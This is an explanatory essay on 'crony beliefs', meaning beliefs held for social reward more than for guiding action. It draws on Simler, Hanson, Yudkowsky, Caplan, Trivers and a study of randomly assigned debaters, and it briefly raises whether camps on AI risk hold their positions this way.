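# Crony beliefs: beliefs held for social reward, and whether positions on AI risk are among them

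## Beliefs that predict and beliefs that do not

A crony belief benefits its holder much more through other people's reactions to it than by helping the holder decide what to do. The writer Kevin Simler introduced the term in his 2016 essay *Crony Beliefs*, which builds on *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, an older essay by the economist Robin Hanson. Both writers want to explain why people hold some opinions firmly and defend them heatedly when nothing in their own lives depends on whether those opinions are correct.

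Suppose a man who works in neither a theatre nor a university is certain that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays. The plays he sees will be the same whether he is right or wrong, and the answer will never change what he has to do. Yet when a friend at dinner says that Shakespeare wrote them, he gets angry and keeps arguing. The same man believes that his daughter's football match starts at six, and when a neighbour tells him that it starts at five, he thanks her. Simler uses the example of the match to make the point that someone who needs a belief in order to act is grateful for a correction. The man's anger at dinner needs a different explanation, because if beliefs served only to guide action, he should not mind being contradicted about the Earl of Oxford.

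On the usual account, beliefs guide action. To believe something is to regard it as true, and people tend to act on what they regard as true. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called beliefs the "maps by which we steer", and Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022) contrasts his view with the many human beliefs that fit it badly. On Ramsey's view, it is odd for people to fight over beliefs that nobody acts on.

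### What should the holder expect to see?

In a series of short essays in 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to spot beliefs that predict nothing. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, he asks what experiences someone who holds a given belief should expect as a result. If there are none, he advises dropping the belief.

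In his example, someone drops a bowling ball from the roof of a building, next to a large clock. The person believes that the building is about 120 metres tall and that gravity accelerates falling things at 9.8 metres per second per second. Nobody can see an acceleration constant, but together the two beliefs predict that the ball will fall for about five seconds (the square root of 2 × 120 / 9.8). If the clock's second hand is at the twelve when the ball leaves the roof, it should be at the one when the person hears the crash. If it is at the three instead, either one of the beliefs or the clock is wrong.

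Yudkowsky gives the example of a student whose professor teaches that Wulky Wilkinsen, an invented novelist, is a "retropositional" author, and that retropositional authors show "alienated resublimation". The student can recite both statements and infer each from the other, but neither helps the student predict what a Wilkinsen novel contains. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs floating, since they connect only to one another. He also asks a stricter question, which is what observations a belief rules out. People once explained living things by a life force, the *élan vital*. They could attribute anything a living thing did to this force, so the idea didn't help them predict what it would do next.

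The belief that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays does make a real prediction. Anyone who holds it should expect a newly found draft of *Hamlet* to be in the Earl's handwriting, and should become less confident if it is in someone else's. The problem with the belief of the man at dinner must therefore be something other than a failure to predict.

The test also does not show whether a belief is true, or even whether it has meaning. In his 2012 essay *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky rejects the view, held by the verificationists of the last century, that a statement has meaning only if some observation could bear on it. For example, no one will ever be able to check the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake, yet its meaning is clear, and it is false.

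Some beliefs are reasonable even though nobody can check them. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes a particle of light sent so far into empty space that the expansion of the universe puts it beyond any possible contact. We should believe that the particle still exists, because its continued existence follows from laws of physics that have passed many tests. Believing that something destroyed it on the way would mean adding an invisible event for which there is no evidence. Beliefs about remote or future things may likewise be well grounded if they follow from a theory that people can test on things within reach.

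### Yudkowsky's improper beliefs

Yudkowsky calls a belief proper if it controls what someone expects. A proper belief can still be foolish, even terrible, as when parents really expect prayer to cure their sick baby. He contrasts proper beliefs with four "improper" kinds, which he thinks are arguably not beliefs at all.

A person has belief in belief when they think it would be good or virtuous to believe something but don't expect what would follow if it were true. Yudkowsky takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and discusses it in *Belief in Belief*. Professing is producing the right sentence when the occasion calls for it, as the students do when a quiz asks about Wilkinsen. Cheering is asserting something to support one's side without trying to persuade anybody. The example in *Professing and Cheering* is a pagan speaker on a panel about science and religion who told the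 story of a primordial cow at great length, evidently proud of how absurd it sounded. *Belief as Attire* describes belief as a way of belonging to a group, like a priest's vestments, a comparison he credits to Hanson.

Of these, belief in belief is the easiest to detect. Yudkowsky borrows a parable from the astronomer Carl Sagan about a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound. When they suggest throwing flour in the air to show its outline, he immediately replies that flour passes through it. Sagan told the story to show how a bad hypothesis escapes refutation. Yudkowsky notices that the man has his excuse ready before each test, so he must know how the test would come out. A man who really expected a dragon would have tried the flour himself, but some part of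 this man's mind contains an accurate picture of a garage with no dragon.

Belief as attire is the kind relevant to the dinner. Yudkowsky doubts that belief in belief or professing can produce much real passion, but he thinks belonging to a group produces it very easily, and that the passion carries over to whatever the group's members say. He writes that the hijackers of September 2001 undoubtedly saw themselves as heroes, but an American in an Alabama bar who said they saw themselves that way would seem to side with the enemy, even though the description was accurate. Americans were expected to call the hijackers cowards. If the man at dinner belongs to a circle of people who doubt Shakespeare, or prides himself on seeing through official stories, then his friend has insulted the group he identifies with.

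Yudkowsky offers this as a suspicion and says he is not an expert. He bases his categories on observation and reflection, without experiments, and one person can fit several at once. The categories also don't fully account for the man at dinner, who seems to mean what he says, because someone can profess or cheer without believing a word.

### What hangs on the answer

Yudkowsky's test concerns what a person expects. The social explanation turns on what a mistake would cost that person, which is a different matter, and arguments about "useless" beliefs often slide from one to the other. There are three separate things that someone might mean by saying that a belief does no work:

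- It predicts nothing at all.
- It predicts something, but its holder will never check.
- It predicts something, but no decision of the holder's depends on it.

A belief can make a testable prediction without mattering to any decision, and the reverse is also possible. A supporter who is sure that the local team will win on Saturday has made a clear prediction and will know the result by that evening. But unless the supporter has bet on the match, nothing they do this week depends on being right. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* gives an example of the reverse, in which people can send a colony ship to a part of the universe so distant that, by the time it arrives, no message could ever come back. They will never learn whether the colonists lived, but they still have to decide whether to build the ship. If they care about the colonists, they have good reason to think hard about whether a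 ship goes on existing once it is out of reach.

| Belief | Does it predict anything? | Will the holder find out? | Does a decision of the holder's depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match starts at five | Yes | Yes, today | Yes, when to leave home |
| The local team will win on Saturday | Yes | Yes, on Saturday | No, without a bet |
| The colony ship will survive out of reach | Yes | Never | Yes, whether to build it |
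| The Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays | Yes, about documents | Only if a document turns up | No |
| Wilkinsen is a retropositional author | No | There is nothing to find out | No, beyond what to write in the quiz |

The social explanation depends only on the last column, not on whether the belief makes predictions. False beliefs do harm through the decisions they lead to. For example, someone who thinks a match starts at six when it starts at five arrives an hour late. When the best thing to do is the same whether a claim is true or false, getting the claim wrong does no harm, so other people's approval can determine what someone believes. Hanson therefore expects the social side of belief to dominate on subjects where other people take a strong interest and mistakes do the believer little harm.

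Simler makes the same point with climate change. Beliefs about the climate lead to many predictions, which scientists constantly check. But he argues that an ordinary person can take no action whose benefit to them depends on who is right. He allows a few exceptions, such as a homeowner on the Florida coast who moves inland to escape the floods, or the owner of an insurance company. Two people can therefore hold the same belief when only one of them is under pressure to get it right.

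"No decision depends on it" means that no decision would turn out worse, by the holder's own standards, if the belief were false. People do vote on their beliefs about the climate, but a single vote almost never changes the result, so a mistaken voter ends up with the same government and the same weather as one who is right. The colony ship builders' decisions depend on their beliefs in this sense only if they care about the colonists. If they want only applause at the launch, a false belief doesn't make the outcome worse for them.

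A lack of stakes is also not enough by itself to distort a belief. The number of chairs in Lisbon's city hall affects almost nobody, and nobody gets angry about it. A lack of consequences removes a check on a belief's accuracy, but something must still bias the belief. On Hanson's and Simler's account, that bias comes from having an audience that cares what one thinks.

### Degrees, signals and motives

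Beliefs come in degrees, which we can write as numbers from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance believes in it to degree 0.7, and if her forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days she gives that chance. Degrees matter here because a social reward can raise someone's confidence without changing which side they are on.

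Even when a belief guides an action, the action may not test how confident the person should be. Suppose that insurance for a trip costs £20 and covers a loss of £400. On average, buying it pays whenever the chance of the loss is above 20/400, or 5 per cent. A traveller who puts the chance at 10 per cent should buy it, and so should one who puts it at 90 per cent. Travellers lose money on average only if their estimate is on the wrong side of 5 per cent, so having money at stake doesn't test whether 10 or 90 per cent is the better estimate.

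A signal is a trait or act that conveys information to others and exists because it does so. A wet coat is evidence of rain, but it isn't a signal, because people don't wet their coats to show that it rained. A peacock's tail is a signal, and so is a uniform. The tail helps the peacock attract peahens, and Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* compares such displays to the sales side of a business, then extends the comparison to the human mind. A belief can work as a signal only when it shows in what people say or do, because others can't observe it directly.

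Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that one wants for reasons other than its truth. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research, follows the psychologist Ziva Kunda in separating accuracy goals, where a person wants to be right, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Someone can have strong goals of both kinds at once. Psychologists usually speak of motivated reasoning when the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

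Almost any wish can motivate a person to reason towards a favoured conclusion. One of the review's examples is a coffee drinker who hears of a study showing that coffee is bad for the health, but would rather go on enjoying it. This wish need not involve an audience. Some psychologists suspect that identity plays a part even here, because the drinker thinks of herself as a coffee person, but Hutmacher and colleagues regard the question as open. Evidence that somebody reasons towards a favoured conclusion therefore does not show that social reward is the cause. A person may also hold a belief for its social reward without having reasoned about it, having picked it up from friends.

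This raises the questions of why people would hold a belief for the sake of others' reactions when merely professing it might work as well, and whether people hold their positions on AI risk this way. The second question applies equally to three camps. People whom others call doomers think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible with little regulation, and AI ethicists are mainly concerned with present harms such as bias and surveillance. In any of these camps, someone who has staked a career on the answer is in a different position from someone who has only voiced an opinion in conversation.

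## Hanson's clothes and Simler's crony beliefs

In 1997, Hanson compared beliefs to clothes. Clothes keep people warm and dry, protect them from injury and help them carry things. Because other people can see them, clothes also show the wearer's wealth, profession and allegiances. Hanson expects this social role to matter more the milder the weather, because people then have less need to dress for the cold, and he thinks beliefs follow the same pattern.

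A belief helps its holder decide what to do, but it also affects how others see the holder. Believing that UFOs are alien craft can make someone seem like an independent thinker, while dismissing them as bunk can make someone seem scientifically educated. In Hanson's comparison of beliefs to clothes, harsh weather stands for a heavy personal penalty for being wrong. He predicts that the practical role dominates in military missions and engineering projects, where mistakes hurt the believer and few other people are watching. He expects the social role to dominate in large elections and in abstract questions of philosophy, religion and science.

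The two roles would not conflict if people could keep them apart. Hanson writes that bikinis might be in fashion in the Arctic if people could wear a parka underneath without anyone noticing. Likewise, people who could easily say one thing and think another would have no reason to believe anything but their best estimate of the truth. Hanson thinks most people find this hard, so the wish to make a good impression affects what they believe as well as what they say.

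In his 2009 book chapter *Enhancing our truth orientation*, Hanson restates the idea in terms of stakes. We may mainly want accurate beliefs when the stakes are high, but when a belief has few direct consequences for us, we "in effect" care mainly about the image it projects. This version omits the 1997 essay's other condition, that people take a strong interest in the subject, so it would wrongly cover beliefs about Lisbon's chairs.

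### The mayor's nephew

Simler explains crony beliefs through a property company called Acme, in a town whose council expects companies to hire its members' friends and relatives. Companies that do so get permits and contracts, while those that refuse get lawsuits and bad press. Acme needs competent staff to finish its buildings on time, but it also hires the mayor's nephew, Robert, as a business analyst, although he is not remotely qualified. Six months later Robert is making spreadsheets and going to meetings like everyone else. The only clue that he was hired as a favor is that his boss works overtime to make up for his mistakes and never fires him.

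The company stands for a mind, the employees for its beliefs and the council for other people. The mind keeps merit beliefs because they help the person act successfully, and crony beliefs because they make a good impression. Simler thinks that even mild social pressure can shape beliefs this way if it is frequent. He retells a story from the economist Russ Roberts about a colleague who argued at a picnic that minimum wage laws can do harm, and whose companions edged away from him on the blanket. Most people can ignore one such reaction, but if people whose opinion they value keep reacting this way, they may begin to doubt their view.

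*Crony Beliefs* lists six kinds of posturing that a belief can serve:

- **Blending in:** holding ordinary opinions to avoid attention.
- **Sticking out:** holding unorthodox ones to show independence, which Simler suspects is a key motive behind conspiracy theories.
- **Sucking up:** flattering the powerful, or showing loyalty to a person or community, as when a parent insists that their son would never do such a thing.
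- **Showing off:** displaying cleverness, kindness or openness. Simler's example is Elon Musk's willingness to consider that the universe is a simulation.
- **Cheerleading:** believing what one wants others to believe, such as that one's own venture will succeed.
- **Jockeying for high ground:** claiming moral or social superiority, for instance by believing that one's own city has more culture than another.

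One belief can serve different purposes with different audiences. A man who thinks the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays stands out at a friend's dinner table but fits in at a meeting of fellow doubters. Simler concludes that an outsider can never be certain which reward led someone to a belief. Because his list covers both conforming and refusing to conform, almost any belief will fit one of its six descriptions, so a fit is not evidence that the belief is a crony.

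Simler warns against treating merit and crony beliefs as two separate categories. He draws a diagram with pragmatic value on one axis and social value on the other, and a belief can fall anywhere on it. The belief that one's team is competent may be high on both, because it helps a person decide whether to stay and makes teammates trust someone who expresses it. Simler uses the labels only when one kind of value far exceeds the other. A crony belief can still be true, just as the mayor's nephew might turn out to be a good analyst. Simler says only that merit beliefs are more likely to be true.

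The philosopher Daniel Williams defends an academic version of the hypothesis in *Socially adaptive belief*. He argues that people sometimes form a belief because they unconsciously expect others to react well to it, and that others often reward groundless beliefs and punish reasonable ones.

### *The Elephant in the Brain*

Simler and Hanson developed these ideas together in their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*. Its chapter *Self-Deception* disputes the older view, dating back to Sigmund and Anna Freud, that people deceive themselves to avoid painful truths. Simler and Hanson doubt that evolution would produce such a wasteful remedy. A general whose army is surrounded could draw a pass through the mountains on his map and feel better, but his soldiers still couldn't march through it. If the aim were to reduce anxiety, a brain could feel less of it without distorting its beliefs. They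 conclude that people deceive themselves mainly to influence others.

They describe four ways this can help. The Madman frightens opponents by seeming committed to a course whatever the consequences. The Loyalist earns trust by sharing a group's beliefs, and the Cheerleader wins people over by being convinced himself. The Cheater escapes blame by not knowing his own bad motives. Simler's essay had already covered loyalty and cheerleading, but the Cheater extends the theory from opinions about the world to people's accounts of why they do things. They argue that people often pursue selfish aims, many of which involve showing off, while sincerely giving nobler reasons.

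In *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hanson for a quick answer on how much human behaviour comes down to signalling. Hanson guessed well over 90 per cent in a rich society, but gave no measurement to support the figure.

Medicine is an awkward example for the comparison with weather, because the stakes are very high. 80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018) describes how doctors treated the dying King Charles. They made him swallow a toxic metal, attached pigeon droppings to his feet and prodded him with a red-hot poker. He died the following week. Hanson suspects that the doctors, whatever they believed about medicine, needed to show the King and the public that they had done everything they could.

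But only the King would die if the treatment was wrong, and nobody at the bedside knew which treatments worked. Hanson told Cowen that people today push medicine on those they love to show that they care. Because neither the patient nor the onlookers know what works, the people pushing the medicine don't much care whether it does. High stakes therefore favour accuracy only when the believer would suffer from a mistake and can tell a good choice from a bad one.

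### The idea as a formula

Hanson and Simler state their idea in words, but it is easy to write as a sum:

value of a belief to its holder = (*p* × *D*) + *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the holder's own action affects the result, *D* is what the holder then gains by having been right, and *S* is what the holder gains from other people's reactions. The product *p* × *D* is the belief's pragmatic value, and *S* is its social value. In this theory, the mind tends to favour the belief with the highest sum of the two.

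Suppose a voter is choosing between two national policies. Policy B would leave her £10,000 better off than policy A, but all her friends support A, and their approval is worth £200 to her. She has one chance in ten million of casting the deciding vote. Suppose also that an electrician's colleagues admire people who don't fuss. If he believes a certain wire is dead and carries on without testing it, their admiration is also worth £200 to him. But the wire is live, there is a 50 per cent chance he will touch it if he thinks it is dead, and he values his life at £2 million. All these figures are invented.

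| | *p* | *D* | Pragmatic value of the accurate belief | Social value of the popular belief | Belief with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 1 in 10,000,000 | £10,000 | £0.001 | £200 | The popular one |
| Electrician | 1 in 2 | £2,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £200 | The accurate one |

The voter would need a one in fifty chance of deciding the election for accuracy to be worth as much to her as her friends' approval (200 / 10,000 = 0.02).

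She doesn't know for certain which policy is better, so her evidence matters too. Suppose it makes B 80 per cent likely to be the better policy, and that choosing the worse one would cost her £10,000 either way. On average, believing in B then gains her (0.8 − 0.2) × £0.001, or £0.0006. Conclusive evidence would raise the gain to £0.001, still far less than £200. Evidence affects only the pragmatic part of the sum, so when that part is close to zero, even perfect evidence can't change which belief has the higher total. This would explain why good arguments sometimes have little effect.

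The result for the voter assumes that she is selfish. If policy B would make each of 50 million people £100 better off, and she cared about a stranger's money as much as her own, *D* would be £5 billion. One ten-millionth of that is £500, more than her friends' approval is worth. If she cared only a hundredth as much about strangers' money, the figure would fall to £5. Simler counts only payoffs to the individual, so his argument is weaker for people who care a lot about others and believe they can help.

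The sum also depends on people acting on what they believe. Simler and Hanson argue that one part of the mind can keep an accurate picture to guide action while another holds a more presentable one, so even a fervent believer in heaven still fears death. On this view, the electrician might sincerely tell his colleagues that the wire was dead and still keep his hand away from it. He would enjoy their admiration at little risk, but it would be harder to find out what he believed.

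*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) presents a formal model in which the value of a belief likewise includes both the benefits of tracking the truth and a social payoff. The model adds a cost for changing one's mind, so a person might keep a belief even after the friends who approved of it have moved away.

### Caplan's cheap errors

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), uses the product *p* × *D* to explain why voters hold mistaken views about economics. He assumes that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and that acting on a false belief costs money. As the cost rises, people allow themselves less error. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. It goes further than rational ignorance, economists' older idea that voters don't bother to learn about politics because a single vote changes nothing. Caplan says that people actively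 avoid the truth when error costs them little. He compares voters to diners at an all-you-can-eat buffet, who keep eating until they want no more.

Caplan thinks people believe whatever feels best and become careful when a mistake looks likely to hurt them. He doesn't think they work out the truth first and then reject it. Many of his students get angry when he tells them that pushing up wages causes unemployment, but they don't ask for a million dollars a year when they apply for jobs.

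In the Soviet Union, Stalin supported the quack biologist Trofim Lysenko, whose theories suited Marxist doctrine and damaged Soviet farming. Some Marxists wanted to purge physics in the same way. Igor Kurchatov, the scientist in charge of the atomic project, warned its political chief, Lavrentiy Beria, that giving up relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb. The regime then abruptly cancelled a conference meant to start the purge. According to Caplan, physics was treated differently from biology because Stalin cared more about the bomb than about the harvest.

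Caplan admits that such examples don't prove his theory, and experiments give it mixed support. The economists Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people were paid for doing well. Most often, payment made no difference to average performance, and no replicated study had eliminated errors of reasoning just by paying more. Caplan replies that experiments last a few hours, whereas people take months or years to acquire expertise, and that volunteers are already trying their best. Most experiments also avoid politics and religion, where people may want to reach a wrong answer. These are fair points, but his main evidence that people are more careful when mistakes would hurt them is still everyday observation.

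*Myth of the Rational Academic*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes Cowen on a different difficulty. If voters lose nothing by being wrong about politics, their views should be far worse than they are. Many people believe in astrology, but few demand that their leaders govern by it. Cowen concludes that Caplan's model must contain more than Caplan has spelled out. The social value of beliefs could be part of what is missing, since a voter who called for government by horoscope would lose the respect of most people she knows.

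Caplan and Simler agree that people are less careful about their beliefs when being wrong does them little harm, but they disagree about what influences those beliefs instead. Caplan includes comfort, pride and excitement as well as social approval, and he thinks some beliefs would make us feel better even on a desert island. Simler and Hanson's argument about the general is weak against this, because a false map harms a general who has to march by it, but on some subjects no decision depends on the answer. Comfort could therefore shape the same beliefs that Simler attributes to social reward.

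### Is nearly everyone's climate belief a crony?

Simler accuses his readers directly. Whatever they believe about climate change, he says, the belief is a crony unless they are radically uncertain. His argument has five steps:

1. Whether a belief is a crony depends on how its holder gains from it, and not on whether it is true.
2. Almost nobody can take an action whose payoff to them depends on whether their belief about the climate is true.
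3. Almost nobody therefore gains anything practical from having an accurate belief.
4. Other people do judge them for what they say about the climate.
5. Their rewards therefore come from other people, and the belief is a crony.

A person can read carefully, be sincere and be right, and still hold a crony belief, because Simler's claim is about why people hold their beliefs. He makes the same claim about most political, religious and ethical beliefs. The economist Tim Harford, in a passage UnHerd quotes, similarly says that for almost everyone the practical consequences of being wrong about the climate are "close to zero".

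A LessWrong reader discussing *Crony Beliefs* objected to step 2 because anyone can bet on future temperatures. Hardly anyone makes such bets, so the objection corrects the wording more than the argument. The reader's better example was the belief that Jupiter's Great Red Spot is a long-lived storm, as astronomers say. It is even harder to profit from being right about that, yet nobody would call the belief a crony. The reader concluded that climate beliefs are suspect because the subject has become political, which makes step 4 the one that matters.

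Even if the first four steps are true, step 5 can mean two things. It may only compare the belief's social and pragmatic value, as Simler's definition does. Many people's beliefs about the climate probably meet that definition, at least if they discuss the subject with friends who care about it. But Simler also says that the mind "hires" such beliefs for the social reward, which is a claim about cause. A woman whose friends all accept climate science gains their approval by accepting it too, but she might accept it just as firmly if they never mentioned it. Simler accuses every reader of holding a crony belief, which is hard to reconcile with his concession in an appendix, *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*, that it is "nearly impossible to prove" that any particular belief is a crony.

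At least four other things can lead people to a belief when accuracy brings them no practical benefit. One is curiosity. People who read about Jupiter for pleasure want to know what the Red Spot is and would be disappointed to learn that their book was wrong. They value being right for reasons that are neither practical nor social.

People also have general habits of accuracy, because working out whether each new claim is worth getting right would take a great deal of effort. Someone who has learned to weigh evidence about train times and medicines may well do the same with glaciers. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes people as fairly good at updating at least some of their beliefs on evidence. Habits can also lead to false beliefs without any social reward. On the Preposterous Universe podcast in 2025, the physicist Sean Carroll introduced the psychologist Gordon Pennycook's view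 that we often accept a claim because it feels right, without stopping to think about it.

Most people, however, have never examined the evidence on the climate and rely on people they consider experts. In *Two Types of Beliefs*, the economist Arnold Kling points out that all beliefs are socially communicated, and suggests that some spread through reasons and others through incentives. Someone who accepts what climate scientists say may be trusting them just as she trusts astronomers. Two people who trust different sources can also reach opposite beliefs without either seeking approval. Social reward might still influence whom they trust, but that would need separate evidence.

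The charge is weakest against people whose work depends on being right. Simler exempts investors and insurers, but a climate scientist whose forecasts fail can also lose funding and standing. Caplan similarly argues that most people can safely believe the American Civil War came before the Revolution, but a history professor who said so could ruin his reputation. In such cases other people reward accuracy, so a belief can have great social value without any pressure towards error.

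A scientist's concern for reputation protects against error only to a point, because colleagues can punish only what they think is a mistake. Caplan says of historical opinions that the danger lies in disagreeing with other people, not in being wrong. If everyone else holds a bizarre view, the person who scoffs at it loses status. Reputation is therefore a better safeguard in fields where measurements can show that the whole profession is wrong.

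### Would a solitary species reason well?

Simler makes an even broader claim, that social incentives cause all our biggest errors in thinking, though he says he has little confidence in it. He imagines *Solo sapiens*, a species as intelligent as ours but with no social life, perhaps descended from orangutans. He thinks its members would still make mistakes, but only "small, random, and correctable" ones.

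A footnote to his own essay contradicts the word "random". When people hear a strange noise in the woods, they tend to take it for a person or an animal, although wind or a falling branch is more likely. This mistake can be useful. Suppose the effort of running away does a solitary ape 1 unit of harm, ignoring a predator does it 100, and predators make 2 in every 100 noises. Running from all 100 noises does 100 units of harm, while ignoring them all does 200. An ape that believes in a predator every time will do better, even though it will be wrong 98 times out of 100, always in the same direction.

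Comfort and motivation can also distort a solitary creature's beliefs. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that someone may play down a danger to stay calm, or expect success to keep trying after repeated failures. A commenter on Kling's post gave the example of belief in an afterlife, which helps many people cope even though they don't use it to impress others or to find their way in the world. *Self-Deception* itself cites a study in which competitive swimmers who were more prone to deceive themselves did better in an important qualifying race. Simler and Hanson could say that the swimmers' confidence discouraged their rivals, but it may instead have helped the swimmers keep going through the pain.

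A solitary species like *Solo sapiens* could also make large mistakes that are hard to correct. An ape that had only its own eyes to go by would probably conclude that the ground is flat and the sun moves across the sky, because it would have no travellers' reports or earlier generation's measurements to check against. Other people give us reasons to believe false things, but they also correct many of our mistakes, as the neighbour does in Simler's football match example by telling him the right time.

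## Why people would believe such things and not merely say them

It seems that anyone could get the social reward for a belief by lying. The voter whose friends all support policy A could tell them she agrees while privately thinking B is better, and so keep both their approval and an accurate opinion. Hanson assumes that most people find this hard, but that needs explaining, because people lie every day.

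The best-known explanation comes from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers. A liar may give himself away through nerves or a careless remark, and he avoids this risk if he convinces himself first. *Evidence for epistemic cronyism* quotes Trivers as saying that we deceive ourselves "the better to deceive others". The psychologist Robert Kurzban compares the part of the mind that talks to other people with a government's press secretary, who can deny a scandal more convincingly if nobody has told her about it.

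Simler treats lying and sincere belief as two ways of getting the same reward. A lie is enough for a small, single occasion, but a complicated story is easier to keep up for years, in front of several audiences, if the person believes it. Sincere belief is also safer under close scrutiny, because people look out for lies and punish them. A lie works better when the belief would conflict with many of the person's other beliefs, or when acting on it would be dangerous. For example, it may be wise to smile at a colleague who keeps undermining you without believing that he is nice.

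The choice between believing something and lying about it can be one-sided, as the invented figures for the voter and the electrician show. Suppose that a lie has a 1 in 100 chance of being discovered, and that either of them would then lose the £200 of approval. Lying costs each of them £2 on average. Sincerely holding the popular belief costs the voter a tenth of a penny, so she does better to believe it. Sincerely believing that the wire is dead costs the electrician £1,000,000, so he should tell his colleagues it is dead without believing it.

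One difficulty is that people are poor at spotting lies. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from true statements 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Trivers and his co-author William von Hippel answer that most such studies use strangers with little at stake, whereas in ordinary life people can question one another and share what they have heard.

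Many people also conform in public for years without ever agreeing. The economist Timur Kuran argued that communist governments in Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989 because many citizens had been hiding their opposition, even from one another. By the reasoning above, these citizens should have come to believe the official doctrine, since a slip was dangerous and one person's private opinion changed nothing. Simler could reply that the doctrine clashed with what they saw in the shops. People in freer countries also conform without agreeing. The philosopher Neil Levy's *Believing in Shmeliefs* (2024) cites internal Fox News messages, disclosed in a lawsuit, as evidence that people at the network spread claims about the 2020 presidential election that they knew to be false.

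Simler accepts that lip service, exaggeration and half-hearted belief lie on a continuum between bald-faced lies and complete conviction. His argument gives a reason why some people would come to believe what they say, but we can't use it to work out how many people in a given group have done so.

### Debaters assigned to a side at random

People usually argue for causes they already favour, so it is hard to know whether arguing has changed their minds. Debating tournaments avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two of them online.

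In each round the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Two teams argued for it and two against. They had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debated for about an hour. Debaters filled in surveys at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and when each debate ended, before they heard the result.

The researchers measured opinions in three ways. They asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true, choosing statements that would help one side. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side in favour would win most of the other debates on the same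 motion. This question excluded their own debate, so the answer reflected confidence in the case and not in their own skill. They also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

For the two probability questions, a more accurate answer gave a debater a better chance of winning a cash prize, so exaggerating in favour of her own side would lower her expected winnings. If she gave a statement probability *r*, her chance of the prize was 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement was true and 1 − *r*² if it was false. If she thought the statement 70 per cent likely, an honest answer would give her a 91 per cent chance of the prize if it was true and 51 per cent if it was false, or 79 per cent on average. If she claimed to be certain, her average chance would fall to 70 per cent.

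At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for and against the motions gave the same answers about the facts. Once they had prepared their speeches, their answers differed:

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that help the motion | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Chance that the side in favour wins elsewhere | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points (online tournaments only) |
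| Gift to the charity that suits the motion, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 of a step, too small to tell from zero | 0.2 of a step |

The debaters' views shifted only slightly. A 7-point gap between the two sides means each debater moved three or four points on average, for instance from 50 to 54 per cent. Across the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. But it took only 15 minutes to appear, and an hour of listening to the other side didn't clearly reduce it. At the online tournaments, most of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day.

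The answers also look sincere. Debaters lost money if they slanted their answers, and after the debate they readily listed more arguments for the other side than they had before it. Only 19 per cent guessed roughly what the researchers were studying, and excluding those debaters did not shrink the effect.

At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues offered €5 for some questions and €50 for others, and found no clear difference in the bias. But even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to be accurate. They had a 65 per cent chance of winning the prize, against 69 per cent for adjudicators, who had no side to argue, so even with €50 at stake, being as accurate as an adjudicator was worth only about €2. The electrician would lose far more from his mistake, so the experiment can't show whether people persuade themselves in a case like his.

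Trivers's explanation also requires that self-persuasion helps people persuade others. Debaters whose opinions happened to suit their side at the start of the tournament received slightly higher marks, but the difference could be due to chance. The shift in opinions also has a simpler explanation. While preparing, debaters thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. If they then judged the motion by the arguments that came to mind, without allowing for this imbalance, their opinions would shift even if the shift did not benefit them. The researchers estimate that the imbalance accounts for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from Trivers's.

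The man at dinner also wants a different sort of reward than the debaters did. He wants his fellow doubters to accept him, whereas the debaters did not have to win anyone's friendship by agreeing. They wanted to persuade a panel of judges, who knew that sides had been assigned at random.

### Williams's socially adaptive beliefs

In his essay for Cardiff University, Daniel Williams distinguishes beliefs we benefit from spreading, such as flattering views of ourselves or our group, from beliefs that benefit us by displaying our traits and loyalties. The debating experiment bears on the first kind but offers little evidence about loyalty.

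His paper *Socially adaptive belief* argues on theoretical grounds that because people depend on one another for almost everything, a mind that ignored how others would react to its beliefs would do badly. He also argues that the hypothesis brings together several findings that psychologists usually explain separately. One is confabulation, in which people sincerely give invented reasons for what they did. Another is what the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls identity-protective cognition, in which people reason so as to protect their standing in a group.

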